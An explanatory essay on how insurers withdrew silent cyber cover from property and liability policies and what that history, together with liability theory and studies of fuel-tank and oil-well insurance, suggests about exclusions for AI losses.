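# What the withdrawal of silent cyber coverage predicts for AI exclusions

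## How insurance can restrain risky conduct, and what silent cover is

Businesses usually carry several insurance policies, each written for a different kind of loss. When a new technology spreads, older policies tend not to mention it, and insurers can end up paying for losses they never meant to cover, as happened with cyber attacks. From about 2014, insurers excluded cyber losses from ordinary property and liability policies much more widely than before, leaving them to the separate cyber policies that some insurers already sold. US insurers have been filing exclusions for losses caused by artificial intelligence (AI) since 2025, and many people expect the same sequence. Some also expect this to improve safety, because a firm that must bear its own AI losses, or pay a premium that reflects them, has a reason to prevent them. About a decade of experience with cyber exclusions gives some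 evidence on whether that happens.

### Which policy pays

Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto in November 2022, after a grandmother's death. A chatbot on Air Canada's website said that a customer could buy a ticket and then claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Another page of the same site ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission", found negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. (Air Canada never explained what kind of chatbot it was, so the software may have been much simpler than today's AI systems.)

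An airline would not make an insurance claim over a C$650 award. But a chatbot can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks, and 100,000 awards of that size would total about C$65 million. The airline's lawyers would then check whether its existing policies covered the loss.

They might begin with commercial general liability (CGL), the standard US business policy for harm to third parties. Under Coverage A of the usual form, which USLI, an insurer, reproduces in its 2007 edition, the insurer pays damages for "bodily injury" or "property damage" and defends the lawsuit. Moffatt lost only money, so Coverage A would not apply. Coverage B covers a list of named wrongs, including false arrest, wrongful eviction and defamation, according to InsuranceXDate's summary of the form. Misinforming a customer about a refund is not on the list. If the chatbot had recommended a dangerous dose of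 a medicine or invented a criminal record for a real person, the CGL insurer would have had to respond to a claim.

A mistake that costs a customer money fits better under professional liability insurance, which US insurers also call errors and omissions (E&O). It pays when a client loses money through a fault in the firm's services, such as a badly wrong cost estimate from an architect who relied on an AI tool. Technology E&O does the same for firms that sell software or computing services, so the company that built the chatbot might have it. The airline might not have it, or its policy might not cover customer service.

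The remaining policies look less likely to pay. Property insurance covers damage to the firm's own buildings and equipment and, usually, income lost while the firm repairs them. Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance covers claims against a company's leaders, so it would apply only if shareholders sued over the C$65 million. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) explains that cyber policies mainly respond to data breaches, network interruptions and privacy claims that follow unauthorised access or a system failure, though they are commonly mistaken for the closest fit. Nobody broke into Air Canada's website, and the chatbot was running when it gave the answer. Most likely, then, no insurer would pay unless the airline had bought unusually broad E&O cover.

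Other AI losses fit the old policies better. The law firm Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* places an autonomous vehicle accident under CGL or product liability, discrimination by a hiring tool under employment practices or D&O insurance, and a lawsuit over exaggerated claims about a company's AI under D&O or cyber. Jones Day was writing for policyholders, who gain from a broad reading, and an insurer's lawyer would dispute some of these placements. Still, many AI losses are familiar injuries that involve new software.

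### The parts of a policy, and who may sell it

A policy's limit is the most the insurer will pay, and its retention (often a deductible) is the part of each loss that the policyholder pays first. A policy may also cap the insurer's total payments for the year. In a CGL policy, the general aggregate limit sets this cap across injury, damage and the named wrongs (PropertyCasualty360, 2013). A small firm might have limits of $1 million per occurrence and $2 million for the year.

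An exclusion removes a kind of loss from cover. Insurers often add one by endorsement, a form attached to the policy to change its cover. Many US insurers take the basic policy and its endorsements from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for the industry, so one new ISO form can spread quickly. Under the standard numbering, a general liability endorsement whose number begins with 21 is an exclusion, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Commercial General Liability Endorsements* (2003).

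Insurers excluded pollution from the general policy and sold cover for it on separate terms long before they did the same with cyber. A firm with little pollution exposure could agree with its insurer to delete the CGL form's pollution exclusion. Other firms could buy pollution liability cover under one of two separate ISO forms, only one of which paid for clean-up.

Insurers also buy insurance, called reinsurance, mostly against very large losses or many losses at once. If a reinsurer excludes a cause of loss and the insurer does not, the insurer bears the whole of that loss. This puts pressure on insurers to exclude that cause from their own policies.

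In the United States, regulation and customer protection also depend on the type of insurer that issues the policy. An admitted insurer holds a state licence and files its policy forms with the state regulator, and a state guaranty fund gives its customers some protection if it fails. A surplus-lines insurer sells cover that admitted insurers will not. According to the *State Licensing Handbook* (2025) of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the state regulators' association, surplus-lines insurers are generally exempt from regulation of their rates and forms, and no guaranty fund protects their customers. Most states require a search for an admitted insurer first, commonly until three have refused. Large buyers with their own risk manager can skip the search.

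New kinds of cover tend to start in surplus lines, because they lack the loss history that conventional pricing needs, and move to admitted insurers once the data exist. The NAIC's *Surplus Lines* (2025) puts surplus-lines premiums at $131 billion in 2024, or 12% of the US property and casualty market. Admitted insurers usually file their exclusions with regulators, while a surplus-lines insurer can write an exclusion, or a whole new AI policy, with much less public record.

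### Silent and affirmative cover

The usual definitions come from *Cyber insurance underwriting risk* (2017), by the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK regulator that supervises insurers. Affirmative cyber risk arises from policies that expressly cover cyber losses. Non-affirmative or "silent" cyber risk arises from "policies that do not explicitly include or exclude coverage for cyber risk". Silent cover is therefore cover that a policyholder has only because the wording neither names nor excludes the cause of the loss. The terms "affirmative" and "silent" are now also used for AI.

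Silent cover arises because many policies describe the harm and leave the cause open. An "all risks" property policy pays for physical damage from any cause it does not exclude, so if a hacker overheats a factory's machinery and the building burns, the policyholder has a fire claim even if nobody decided to insure hacking. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the problem is harder to pin down with AI. With silent cyber, the question is usually whether a cyber event lies inside some other loss. An AI dispute may depend on whether the software caused the loss, was the tool someone used to cause it, was itself the faulty product, or was just part of the background. If a manager rejects a job applicant after glancing at an AI ranking, more than one of these descriptions could fit.

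Silence also lasts because an insurer that adds an exclusion while its rivals do not may lose customers, particularly in a soft market, when cover is plentiful and cheap. *Cyber underwriting risk* (Sweeney, 2019), a letter from the Prudential Regulation Authority to insurers' chief executives, lists market conditions and pressure from brokers among the obstacles insurers reported in a 2018 survey, along with a lack of data, models and expertise. Some policies are also hard to write a clean exclusion for. An earlier letter in the same series, also titled *Cyber underwriting risk* (Moulder, 2016), gives directors and officers (D&O) insurance as an example, since its purpose is to cover the broad range of risks that directors face.

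Courts tend to resolve real ambiguity in a policy in the customer's favour, because the insurer wrote the wording and the customer mostly took it as offered. Jones Day lists the related rules that an exclusion must be clear, that courts read it narrowly, and that words carry the meaning an ordinary person would give them. Some US courts relax this approach for large buyers who negotiated their own terms. Moulder adds that the more publicity cyber attacks received, the harder it became for an insurer to argue that an all-risks policy had never been meant to include them. An insurer that knows about a risk and doesn't change its wording increasingly appears to have accepted that risk.

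Moulder reported almost universal agreement that silent cyber could produce large losses, but most insurers could not show a robust way to quantify or manage it. Aviation underwriters used no exclusions and said the risk was zero or minimal, which the regulator found "concerning". Boards often had no clear strategy.

About eighteen months after that letter, the survey behind Sweeney's letter found that estimates of silent exposure in property, marine and aviation business ranged from zero to the full policy limits. Some of that spread reflected real differences between the insurers' books of business, but Sweeney attributed much of it to how each firm perceived the risk. There was little sign that boards received reports on silent cyber. Claims departments also struggled to recognise silent cyber claims, which may be the most damaging finding, because an insurer that records a fire caused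 by hacking as an ordinary fire collects no data from which to price hacking.

Silent cover could well recur with AI. Financier Worldwide's *Silent AI* (2025) describes policies that could pay for AI losses that nobody had priced in. It adds that employees use AI tools without telling their employer, so a firm may be unable to answer an insurer's questions accurately even if the insurer asks. Regulation Tomorrow cites research by the broker Gallagher in which one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already had AI-related losses, though the survey gathered impressions and gave no loss amounts. The same article raises accumulation risk, the chance that one event causes losses under many policies at once. Thousands of firms rely on a few model developers, so a single fault could affect all of them.

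The Prudential Regulation Authority suggested three remedies for silent cyber: charge for the risk and cover it explicitly, exclude it, or put a specific limit on it. Its stated aims were to keep insurers sound and to ensure that policyholders knew what they had bought. Improving security at the insured firms was not a stated aim, so any improvement that came from ending silent cyber was a side effect.

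### How an insurer can influence conduct

Economists have long worried that insurance can encourage risky conduct through moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Insurers also face adverse selection, the tendency of riskier buyers to seek cover when the insurer cannot tell them apart from safer ones. Insurers have to manage both problems to stay in business, and the methods they use can change how policyholders behave. *Regulation by Liability Insurance* (Baker and Swedloff, 2013) sorts these methods into seven categories, which this section condenses into four.

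An insurer can restrain a firm by refusing cover, but only if the firm needs insurance to operate because a law, a lender or a customer demands it. In the United States, for example, the terms of car loans and state financial responsibility laws made car insurance nearly universal.

An insurer can price by risk, charging careful policyholders less. Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, make the best-known case that insurers can do some of a safety regulator's work. Their shorter version for the Cato Institute gives the example of Lojack, a transmitter that helps the police find stolen cars. Insurers often took 20% off the premium for drivers who fitted one. Buyers can see from the discount what a precaution is worth and decide whether to take it.

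An insurer can attach conditions that require the policyholder to take a precaution before the policy starts, or to limit the damage after an accident or forfeit the claim. Retentions and limits work less directly, by leaving part of the loss with the policyholder. Insurers also rely on the answers in the application form. Checking every answer in advance would cost too much, so many insurers wait until there is a claim, examine that policyholder's application closely, and may cancel the policy if they find an important falsehood.

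Insurers can also help before or after a loss. Pollution insurers send engineers to inspect landfills, and liability insurers choose defence lawyers and manage settlements. Baker and Swedloff observe that this advice comes with an unusual guarantee, since the insurer has to pay for the loss if its advice fails, while a consultant pays only if someone proves negligence.

Insurance does not always restrain risky conduct. D&O insurance, which may be one of the lines that covers AI claims, is a counterexample. Baker and Swedloff draw on research from 2005 to 2010 into policies for public companies, which found that price differences were small and that insurers neither gave discounts for specific precautions nor required safety commitments as a condition of cover. One industry veteran recalled sending detailed recommendations to a customer, who returned them and did not want a copy in its files.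 The researchers' explanation was that executives buy this insurance with shareholders' money and do not want an insurer to supervise them.

Hardly anyone disputes that insurers have these tools, but people disagree about whether the tools do more than offset the carelessness that insurance itself creates. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) uses the term "net regulatory effect" for cases where they reduce harm below what it would have been without insurance. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thinks insurance could have this effect on the leading AI developers, but only under a carefully designed insurance mandate. Sceptics point to insurers that underpriced risk to win customers, or that taught policyholders to tick boxes.

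On this view, silent cover is close to the worst arrangement. The policyholder has some protection, and hence some moral hazard, while an insurer that does not know it carries the risk cannot price it, ask about it or advise on it. Only the general retention and limit still encourage care. This is the main reason to think that ending silent cover might make firms safer. But an exclusion only ends the cover, and several other things have to happen before anyone is better protected. For an airline with a chatbot, they would run as follows.

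1. Removal. The airline's existing insurers exclude losses caused by AI, and the exclusion holds up in court.
2. Replacement. Some insurer offers affirmative cover for chatbot errors, and the airline buys it.
3. Pricing or conditions. That insurer can tell a well-tested chatbot from a poor one, and it charges more for the poor one or refuses to cover it until the airline fixes it.
4. More care. The airline changes how it builds and checks the chatbot, as well as how it fills in the application.
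5. Fewer losses. Fewer customers get wrong answers. If the same number do, and simply go uncompensated, the exclusion has moved the loss from the insurer to the customers and prevented nothing.

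## What cover, exclusion and priced cover each do to a firm's care

More care, the fourth link in that chain, depends largely on whether a precaution saves the firm more than it costs, and insurance changes how much it saves. In *On Liability and Insurance*, Shavell (1982) examined how liability and insurance together affect people's efforts to avoid accidents, both when insurers can see those efforts and when they cannot. He assumed that people could pay whatever they owed. Shavell (1986) dropped that assumption in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, and the results bear directly on exclusions.

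### One safeguard, two firms

Suppose a company that services elevators uses an AI system to decide which ones need repair. Each year there is a 4% chance that the system misses a fault and causes an accident that does $50 million of harm to passengers. For $300,000 a year, the company could have an engineer check the system's decisions, which would cut the chance to 2%. These numbers are invented. Expected harm is the chance of the accident times its size, so the engineer would lower it from $2 million a year to $1 million. Spending $300,000 to prevent $1 million of expected harm is worthwhile for society as a whole.

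The company may see it differently. In a simple version of Shavell's model, an uninsured firm chooses its spending on care, x, to make this sum as small as possible:

x + p(x) · min(L, A)

Here p(x) is the chance of an accident when the firm spends x, L is the harm, and A is the firm's assets. The last term is the smaller of L and A because a court cannot collect more than the firm has. The table applies the formula to a large firm with $100 million of assets and a small one with $10 million, and adds the two kinds of insurance.

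| Arrangement | Firm's expected yearly cost without the engineer | With the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Silent cover at a flat premium, either firm | $0 | $300,000 |
| Exclusion, large firm | $2 million | $1.3 million |
| Exclusion, small firm | $400,000 | $500,000 |
| Cover priced by risk, either firm | $2 million | $1.3 million |

Under silent cover the insurer pays for the accident, and the premium (which the table leaves out) is the same whether or not an engineer checks anything, so neither firm hires one. Real policies cover less than this. With a $1 million retention, the engineer would save the firm 2% of $1 million, or $20,000 a year, and an accident would probably raise the next premium too. A low limit gives a firm a stronger reason to take care. If the large firm's policy paid only $1 million per accident, the firm would bear the other $49 million and would already want the engineer.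 Silent cover therefore makes a firm much more careless only where the limit is high compared with the possible loss, and an exclusion can undo only the carelessness that the cover caused.

After an exclusion, the large firm saves $1 million by hiring the engineer, so it does. The small firm can lose at most its $10 million, and halving the chance of that saves it only $200,000. That is less than the engineer's cost, so it doesn't hire one. Hiring the engineer would pay for itself only at a firm with at least $15 million of assets. Economists call the small firm judgment-proof, meaning its assets are smaller than the harm it might have to pay for. The term covers firms that could pay most of a judgment as well as those with no assets.

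If an insurer charges a fair price, equal to the expected loss, and can check whether the firm has the engineer, hiring one cuts the premium from $2 million to $1 million, so any insured firm would do it. But the small firm would rather go uninsured, which costs it $400,000 a year, than spend $1.3 million on the policy and the engineer. Four-fifths of the premium would pay for harm that would otherwise fall on the passengers. A cheaper policy with a $30 million limit would not protect the firm, because the remaining $20 million of the claim would still bankrupt it. Only cover above $40 million would save any of its own money.

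An exclusion with nothing to replace it resembles a ban on liability insurance, which Shavell considered. The Soviet Union had such a ban, apparently because it feared that insured people would take less care. In Shavell's model, a ban generally lowers care if insurers could have seen what their customers were doing, and presumably raises it if they could not. Silent AI cover fits the second case, because the insurer does not ask about the engineer. The theory therefore supports the hope that an exclusion makes firms more careful, provided they have enough to lose.

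### Whether to use the AI at all

Suppose now that both firms can choose whether to use the AI, and that it earns each of them $1 million a year before accident costs. Under silent cover, both use it without the engineer. After an exclusion, the large firm stops using it, which is the right decision for society, because even with the engineer the system costs the firm $1.3 million. The small firm keeps using it without an engineer, since it expects to pay $400,000 and make a profit of $600,000. Its passengers suffer $2 million of expected harm a year and can recover only a fifth of it.

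The exclusion has prevented half of the accidents in this two-firm industry, but the firm that handles the remaining elevators takes less care and can pay less. If the two firms compete, the small one may well take over the large one's contracts, and then the exclusion prevents very little. If the AI system were more profitable, earning $1.5 million, the large firm would keep using it and hire the engineer, while the small firm would behave as before.

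### What changes with other assumptions

The example assumes that firms are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about average costs. Even the large firm then has no particular reason to insure, since a fair premium costs the same on average as bearing the loss, and a real premium also covers the insurer's staff and offices. Yet many firms, including small ones, buy liability insurance. Some owners have their savings in the business and fear losing them, and others want the insurer's lawyers. In Shavell's model, a risk-averse firm buys no cover below some level of assets and full cover above it, if the insurer can observe care. In the elevator example, that level would lie somewhere between $1.3 million and $50 million, depending on how much the owners dislike risk. An exclusion also harms risk-averse owners by leaving them exposed to the loss. *On the Social Function and the Regulation of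 Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2000) counts protection against financial risk, for both injurers and victims, as part of the ideal outcome.

The example also assumes strict liability, under which the firm pays whenever it causes an accident. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If a court would count hiring the engineer as reasonable care, the small firm would hire one, because it would then spend $300,000 and owe nothing, instead of facing an expected $400,000 in liability. Firms with as little as $7.5 million, half the previous threshold, would therefore take care under negligence. The rule works less well for the decision to use the AI, because either firm would now deploy it with an engineer, at a cost of $300,000, and leave passengers to bear $1 million a year in expected harm.

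All of this depends on victims winning their cases. According to the abstract of Mark Geistfeld's *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, posted by the law professor Robinette, many tort scholars expect negligence to be infeasible to prove for most AI harms because AI decisions are so opaque. Geistfeld still doubts that strict liability would serve victims better, since it would raise the total cost of insurance. A claim that fails gives a firm about as little reason to take care as one that nobody brings. If passengers could recover only one time in four, an engineer would save even the large firm just $250,000, so it would not hire one.

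The effect of insurance on care also depends on what the insurer can verify. An insurer can confirm that the engineer is on the payroll more easily than it can confirm that the engineer reads the system's output before approving it. Shavell expects insurers to reward safety devices that they can verify easily, and to have more trouble rewarding careful conduct. In his example, an electric utility with $200 million has to buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. If better training would not lower its premium, the utility might skip the training, although without insurance it might have paid for the training to protect its own $200 million. Compulsory insurance can therefore make a firm less careful than it would be with no insurance.

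A customer might also demand proof of insurance. The owner of an office tower has reason to, because injured passengers would probably sue the owner too. Suppose the owner insists on $10 million of cover for AI accidents and an insurer prices it by risk. The small firm then pays a premium and still stands to lose its own assets. Hiring the engineer reduces both costs and brings the total from $800,000 to $700,000, so the firm hires the engineer and keeps the contract. If the owner asks for only $1 million of cover, the engineer saves the firm $220,000 in all, which is still less than the engineer costs. A certificate for a general liability policy that excludes AI would not make the firm more careful, even if it satisfied the owner. It is hard to guess how many customers will ask for AI cover and read the endorsements.

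### When insurance reduces harm on balance

The large firm would have hired an engineer if it had been uninsured, so an insurer that persuades it to hire one only restores the care that insurance had reduced. Sceptics of insurance as a form of regulation think most of what insurers do is like this.

Trout accepts the point and builds a framework around it, starting from an ideal world without insurance in which firms are rational and well informed, courts work, and everyone takes the right amount of care. Insurance could not reduce harm on balance in that world. The first step is therefore to identify what makes real, uninsured firms depart from the ideal. Those causes determine the most improvement insurers could bring. The second step is to judge whether insurers' efforts outweigh the moral hazard, which grows as coverage limits rise. The outcome depends on the kind of policyholder, risk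 and insurer, and on the structure of the market.

Lack of assets is the best-known departure from the ideal. Trout also lists overconfidence, hope of a government bailout, financial distress, and competition that discourages spending on safety research. Even a firm with plenty to lose can be overconfident. If the large elevator firm believed that an engineer would cut the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.5%, the engineer would appear to save only $250,000. An insurer that had seen accidents at other companies could correct the mistake through the premium.

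An overconfident firm, however, would think the premium absurdly high and decline the policy, much as the small firm declines it because it has few assets. Insurers could do the most good with the firms that least want to buy from them, which is why Trout wants a mandate. These firms' reluctance also makes an exclusion a weak tool, because the exclusion takes away whatever insurance they had and does not require them to replace it. Safety research is a partial exception, because a firm that pays for it cannot easily stop rivals from copying the results, while an insurer with a large share of the market benefits when all its customers adopt safer practices. Car insurers, for instance, jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes.

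Trout expects insurers to help least with harm to a firm's own customers, especially small and frequent harm such as a chatbot's wrong refund advice, because customers can take their business elsewhere. The room for improvement is greatest for rare accidents that cause more than $100 million of harm to outsiders, who have no such power over the firm. Trout also finds that liability without fault suits insurance better than negligence does, since it makes it harder for lawyers to argue that a policyholder isn't responsible. In the elevator example, negligence got the small firm to take care, so the framework and the simple model favor different rules, at least where the firm has no insurance.

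The framework is mostly theoretical and does not measure the size of the corrections. It is more useful for picking out promising cases than for predicting their outcomes. Studies of other industries are a better guide to outcomes, and two good ones concern pollution.

### Fuel tanks in Michigan

Underground fuel tanks rust and leak, and cleaning up a serious leak can cost more than a small gas station will ever earn. Fines do not solve the problem, because small firms can escape them by declaring bankruptcy (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther 2011, *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*). In 1988 federal rules required tank owners to show that they could pay for leaks, either with private insurance of at least $1 million per leak or through a state fund with comparable cover.

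Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds. State funds typically charged about $100 a tank each year, whatever the tank's age or condition, and fuel taxes covered most of the cost. By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund open. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 its tank owners had to buy private insurance.

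Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, used this split to test whether priced insurance prevents leaks. One large private insurer's rates ran from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. Of three insurers approached in 1997 about a station with bare steel tanks from 1975, one refused and the others quoted $3,800 and $5,610. By the study's estimate, an owner of three 25-year-old tanks would save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them a year early, while bringing the work forward would cost about $2,700.

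Between 1990–94 and 1996–2003, reported leaks in Michigan fell from 6.51 to 2.56 a year per 100 facilities. They also fell in Illinois, from 5.23 to 2.82, and in Indiana, from 3.62 to 1.84, partly because federal technical standards were tightening everywhere. Michigan's annual rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 facilities than Illinois's, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's starting rate. Over eight years, that difference amounts to about 3,200 fewer leaks and $400 million less in clean-up costs.

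About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from stations that stayed open, which got rid of old tanks faster than similar stations elsewhere. The rest came from stations that eventually closed. Those that closed in Michigan had been leakier, although Michigan did not lose a larger share of its stations than Illinois did. Priced insurance seems to have changed both how carefully firms operated and which firms survived, as the model predicts.

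The study's main weakness is that only one state changed its system. Michigan began with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve, and the study's margins of error allow for mistakes in the records but not for another event that affected only Michigan. Owners with private insurance might also have hidden more leaks. Yin and colleagues think this unlikely, since the penalty for failing to report was $11,000 a day and buyers routinely test a site before purchase. They wanted to see the result repeated in the nine other states that later closed their funds.

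Even taken at face value, the result concerns only part of what an AI exclusion would have to achieve. Michigan's owners moved from flat-rate cover to priced cover, which is a fair analogy for replacing silent AI cover with a well-priced AI policy. But federal law required them to have cover throughout, whereas a deployer whose insurer excludes AI can usually go without AI cover.

### Oil wells in Texas

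Oil and gas producers in Texas were initially closer to the small elevator firm's position. Many were tiny and could go bankrupt, leaving the state with an unplugged well, which can pollute groundwater. A 2001 law required every producer to post a bond. Producers could deposit cash or pay an insurer for a surety bond. With a surety bond, the insurer promised to cover environmental costs up to a set amount if the producer failed. Insurers based premiums on the producer's finances and safety record. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) measured the effects of the law.

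An earlier version of the study, in Boomhower (2015), *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, explains that each firm had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, in a month set by the date of its first application. For a year from March 2002, the study could therefore compare firms that had to post bonds with otherwise similar firms that did not yet have to.

According to Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*, about 15% of established firms exited during that year, up from 9% the year before. The rate was 28% among the smallest fifth of firms and stayed at 7% among the largest fifth. The smallest four-fifths also cut their output by about 5% once they had to comply. Similar comparisons for the years before and after show no measurable drop in output at licence renewal.

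Environmental results improved too. Exiting firms abandoned about 3 unplugged wells a month, down from about 16. Violations of water protection rules fell by roughly a quarter, and well blowouts fell by 69%, or by 51% when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), a summary of the study, notes that violations fell among small drillers but did not meaningfully change among large ones. One would expect this difference if lack of assets had been the problem.

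The evidence that the rule drove out small firms is stronger than the evidence that it made the remaining firms more careful. The staggered renewals isolate the first effect quite cleanly. For violations and blowouts, the study compares the years before and after June 2001, when the law passed, nine months before the first firms had to comply. Firms may have been preparing to comply in those months, or something else may have changed. Part of the improvement also came from the worst operators leaving. Boomhower explains that if insurers cannot observe a firm's precautions at all, a bond rule changes which firms stay in business but not how much care they take.

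Some exits should not count as successes. In a 2003 bill analysis by the Texas House Research Organization, supporters of looser rules argued that many small producers could not get bonds at a reasonable price. They had an interest in saying so, but an insurer's paperwork can cost more than the risk on a small well, and that cost might close a firm whose wells were safe. Small firms that deploy AI could have the same problem with insurance.

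The bonds did not eliminate the problem of abandoned wells either. IEEFA, an energy research institute, reports that the Texas regulator estimated it would cost $202 million to plug the abandoned wells approved for state-funded work, the highest figure in the programme's history. Some of the risk may have moved to other firms. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, finds that low-revenue wells are especially likely to pass to firms with lower revenue, and that wells which change hands are less likely to be plugged. The study's data come from California, Texas, Colorado and Pennsylvania, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026).

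An AI exclusion could likewise encourage large firms to contract risky work out to small firms with little to lose. The large elevator firm gave up a system that earned $1 million because its accident costs were $1.3 million. It could instead hire the small firm to run the system, and the two could share the $600,000 that the small firm clears because it has so little to lose. Shavell's remedy is to make the client liable for its contractor's accidents as well. This works to the extent that the client has assets at stake and some control over how the contractor does the job.

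## How cyber losses were taken out of property and liability policies

Insurers took about twenty years to remove cyber losses from ordinary policies. In the United States, they excluded lost data from general liability insurance in the early 2000s and stolen personal information in 2014. Property insurers made the change later, led largely by the London market, after a 2017 cyberattack caused enormous claims and UK supervisors told insurers to make clear whether their policies covered cyber losses.

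### Data and privacy in US liability policies

Coverage A of the general liability policy pays for property damage, and it was once unclear whether data counted as property. *Five Approaches to Insuring Cyber Risks* (French, 2022) describes how the Insurance Services Office (ISO) dealt with this in two steps. In 2001, ISO changed the definition of property damage to leave out electronic data, on the ground that data is not tangible. In 2004, it added an exclusion for damages arising from lost, corrupted or inaccessible data. After that, if a contractor caused a power surge that burnt out a customer's server, the contractor's insurer would pay for the server but not for rebuilding the records on it.

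Theft of personal information was a separate problem, because copying a file damages nothing. Companies that suffered data breaches turned to Coverage B, whose list of named wrongs includes publishing material that violates someone's right of privacy. In the best-known case, hackers took personal details from about 77 million accounts on Sony's PlayStation Network in April 2011, and customers filed dozens of lawsuits. Sony asked its liability insurers to defend it. In *Zurich American Insurance v. Sony* (2014), a New York trial judge accepted that a publication had taken place but ruled that the policy covered only publication by Sony itself, not by the hackers. Sony appealed, and the parties settled in 2015 before the appeal court ruled.

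Courts elsewhere asked whether the data had been published at all. In a Connecticut case, *Recall Total v. Federal Insurance*, tapes with data on about 500,000 IBM employees fell out of a van and were taken. The insurer won because there was no evidence that anyone had read them. In Virginia, a medical records company left patients' files where an ordinary web search could find them. A federal court ruled in *Travelers v. Portal Healthcare* that this was publication and that Travelers had to pay for the company's defence. On these rulings, a firm that exposed records through its own mistake had a better claim than one whose records were stolen, which is an odd result if insurance is meant to reward good security.

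Two ISO endorsements dated May 2014, CG 21 06 and CG 21 07, exclude liability for access to or disclosure of confidential or personal information. French quotes CG 21 07, which also excludes the cost of notifying customers, monitoring their credit and hiring forensic investigators. CG 21 06 makes an exception for physical injury in its exclusion for lost or corrupted data, while CG 21 07 does not. For example, if a firm corrupts a clinic's allergy records and a patient receives the wrong drug, the data exclusion in CG 21 06 does not apply to the patient's injury.

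Insurers had won the Sony case, but one trial judge's ruling did not bind courts in other states, and arguing the same point in each would have been expensive. French adds that insurers also had a commercial reason to exclude cyber losses, because they could then sell separate policies to cover them.

The ISO forms dealt with data, which is only part of cyber risk. If a hacker had turned up a building's boiler and scalded a tenant, neither endorsement would clearly have applied, and the general liability insurer would probably still have had to cover the claim. Exclusions were rarer still in the UK, where Moulder reported in 2016 that liability insurers did not use them widely.

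### What NotPetya did

Some property insurers had cyber exclusions too. ISO's standard commercial property form excluded electronic data from the property it covered. London insurers had been using two clauses, NMA2914 and NMA2915, since January 2001, according to *London Market Cyber Exclusions* (2020), a guide by the insurance broker BMS. These clauses excluded losses from computer viruses, except when a virus led to a fire or explosion. Moulder found no widespread exclusions in property insurance, so many policies evidently had neither clause. Large companies also negotiate their own terms, and some had asked their insurers to cover data.

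On June 27, 2017, malware now known as NotPetya spread through the networks of companies around the world. It started in Ukraine, where many businesses used accounting software called M.E.Doc to send tax data to the government. Attackers had broken into the software's maker and used its updates to get into customers' systems. *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023), a decision by the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey, describes what happened to one victim, the US drug company Merck. Merck had a server in Ukraine that checked for M.E.Doc updates automatically. NotPetya reached about 10,000 of Merck's machines within ninety seconds of the first infection and about 20,000 within five minutes. The total eventually passed 40,000, and Merck said the attack disrupted its manufacturing, research and sales.

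NotPetya was destructive malware that encrypted files and displayed a ransom demand like ransomware. It reached at least 64 countries, including Russia, where it hit the oil company Rosneft. Worldwide damage reportedly exceeded $10 billion, according to The Record's *Mondelez and Zurich reach settlement in NotPetya cyberattack insurance suit*. Property Claim Services, which compiles insurers' disaster losses, put the insured part at roughly $3 billion and attributed about 90% of it to policies not written for cyber. Merck alone claimed about $1.4 billion, so that percentage depends heavily on a few very large property claims.

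The two policyholders whose NotPetya disputes became famous had cover that was not really silent, although people in insurance usually cite NotPetya as the event that exposed silent cyber. Merck's property policies defined physical damage to include the "destruction, distortion or corruption of any computer data" and also covered income lost when a malicious act stopped the company's computers. Mondelez, the US snack maker, had a policy that covered damage from "the malicious introduction of machine code", as SC Media reported. By the UK regulator's definition, that is affirmative cover inside a property policy. The insurers had agreed to pay for damaged data but may never have worked out what it would cost if most of a company's computers failed at once.

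### The war exclusion in court

Merck's insurers could hardly argue that their policies did not cover damage to data, so they relied on an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its armed forces or its agents. Kroll, a security consultant they had hired, concluded that people working for or on behalf of Russia had very likely carried out the attack.

Merck had 26 policies, with total limits of $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible. More than 30 insurers were in the case at first, but most settled, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024). The eight that remained at the appeal were disputing $699 million under the war exclusion.

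These insurers conceded that "warlike" might not describe NotPetya. They argued that "hostile" did, because it can mean unfriendly or showing a desire to harm, so the exclusion should apply to any government action taken out of ill will. The trial court rejected this argument in December 2021, and the Appellate Division agreed in May 2023. An insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies, and courts usually read exclusions narrowly, but these insurers proposed the broadest dictionary meaning of "hostile". The court held that the word, read in context, required military action, which did not include an attack on a company that sold accounting software to civilian customers.

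Earlier cases supported the same conclusion, because no court had applied a war exclusion outside a clear war or concerted military action. Courts had applied the exclusions when Vietnam veterans sued a maker of the herbicide Agent Orange, and when a military flare drifted onto a milk plant near Saigon and burned it. They had refused to do so when hijackers blew up a Pan Am aircraft, and when Hamas fired rockets into Israel.

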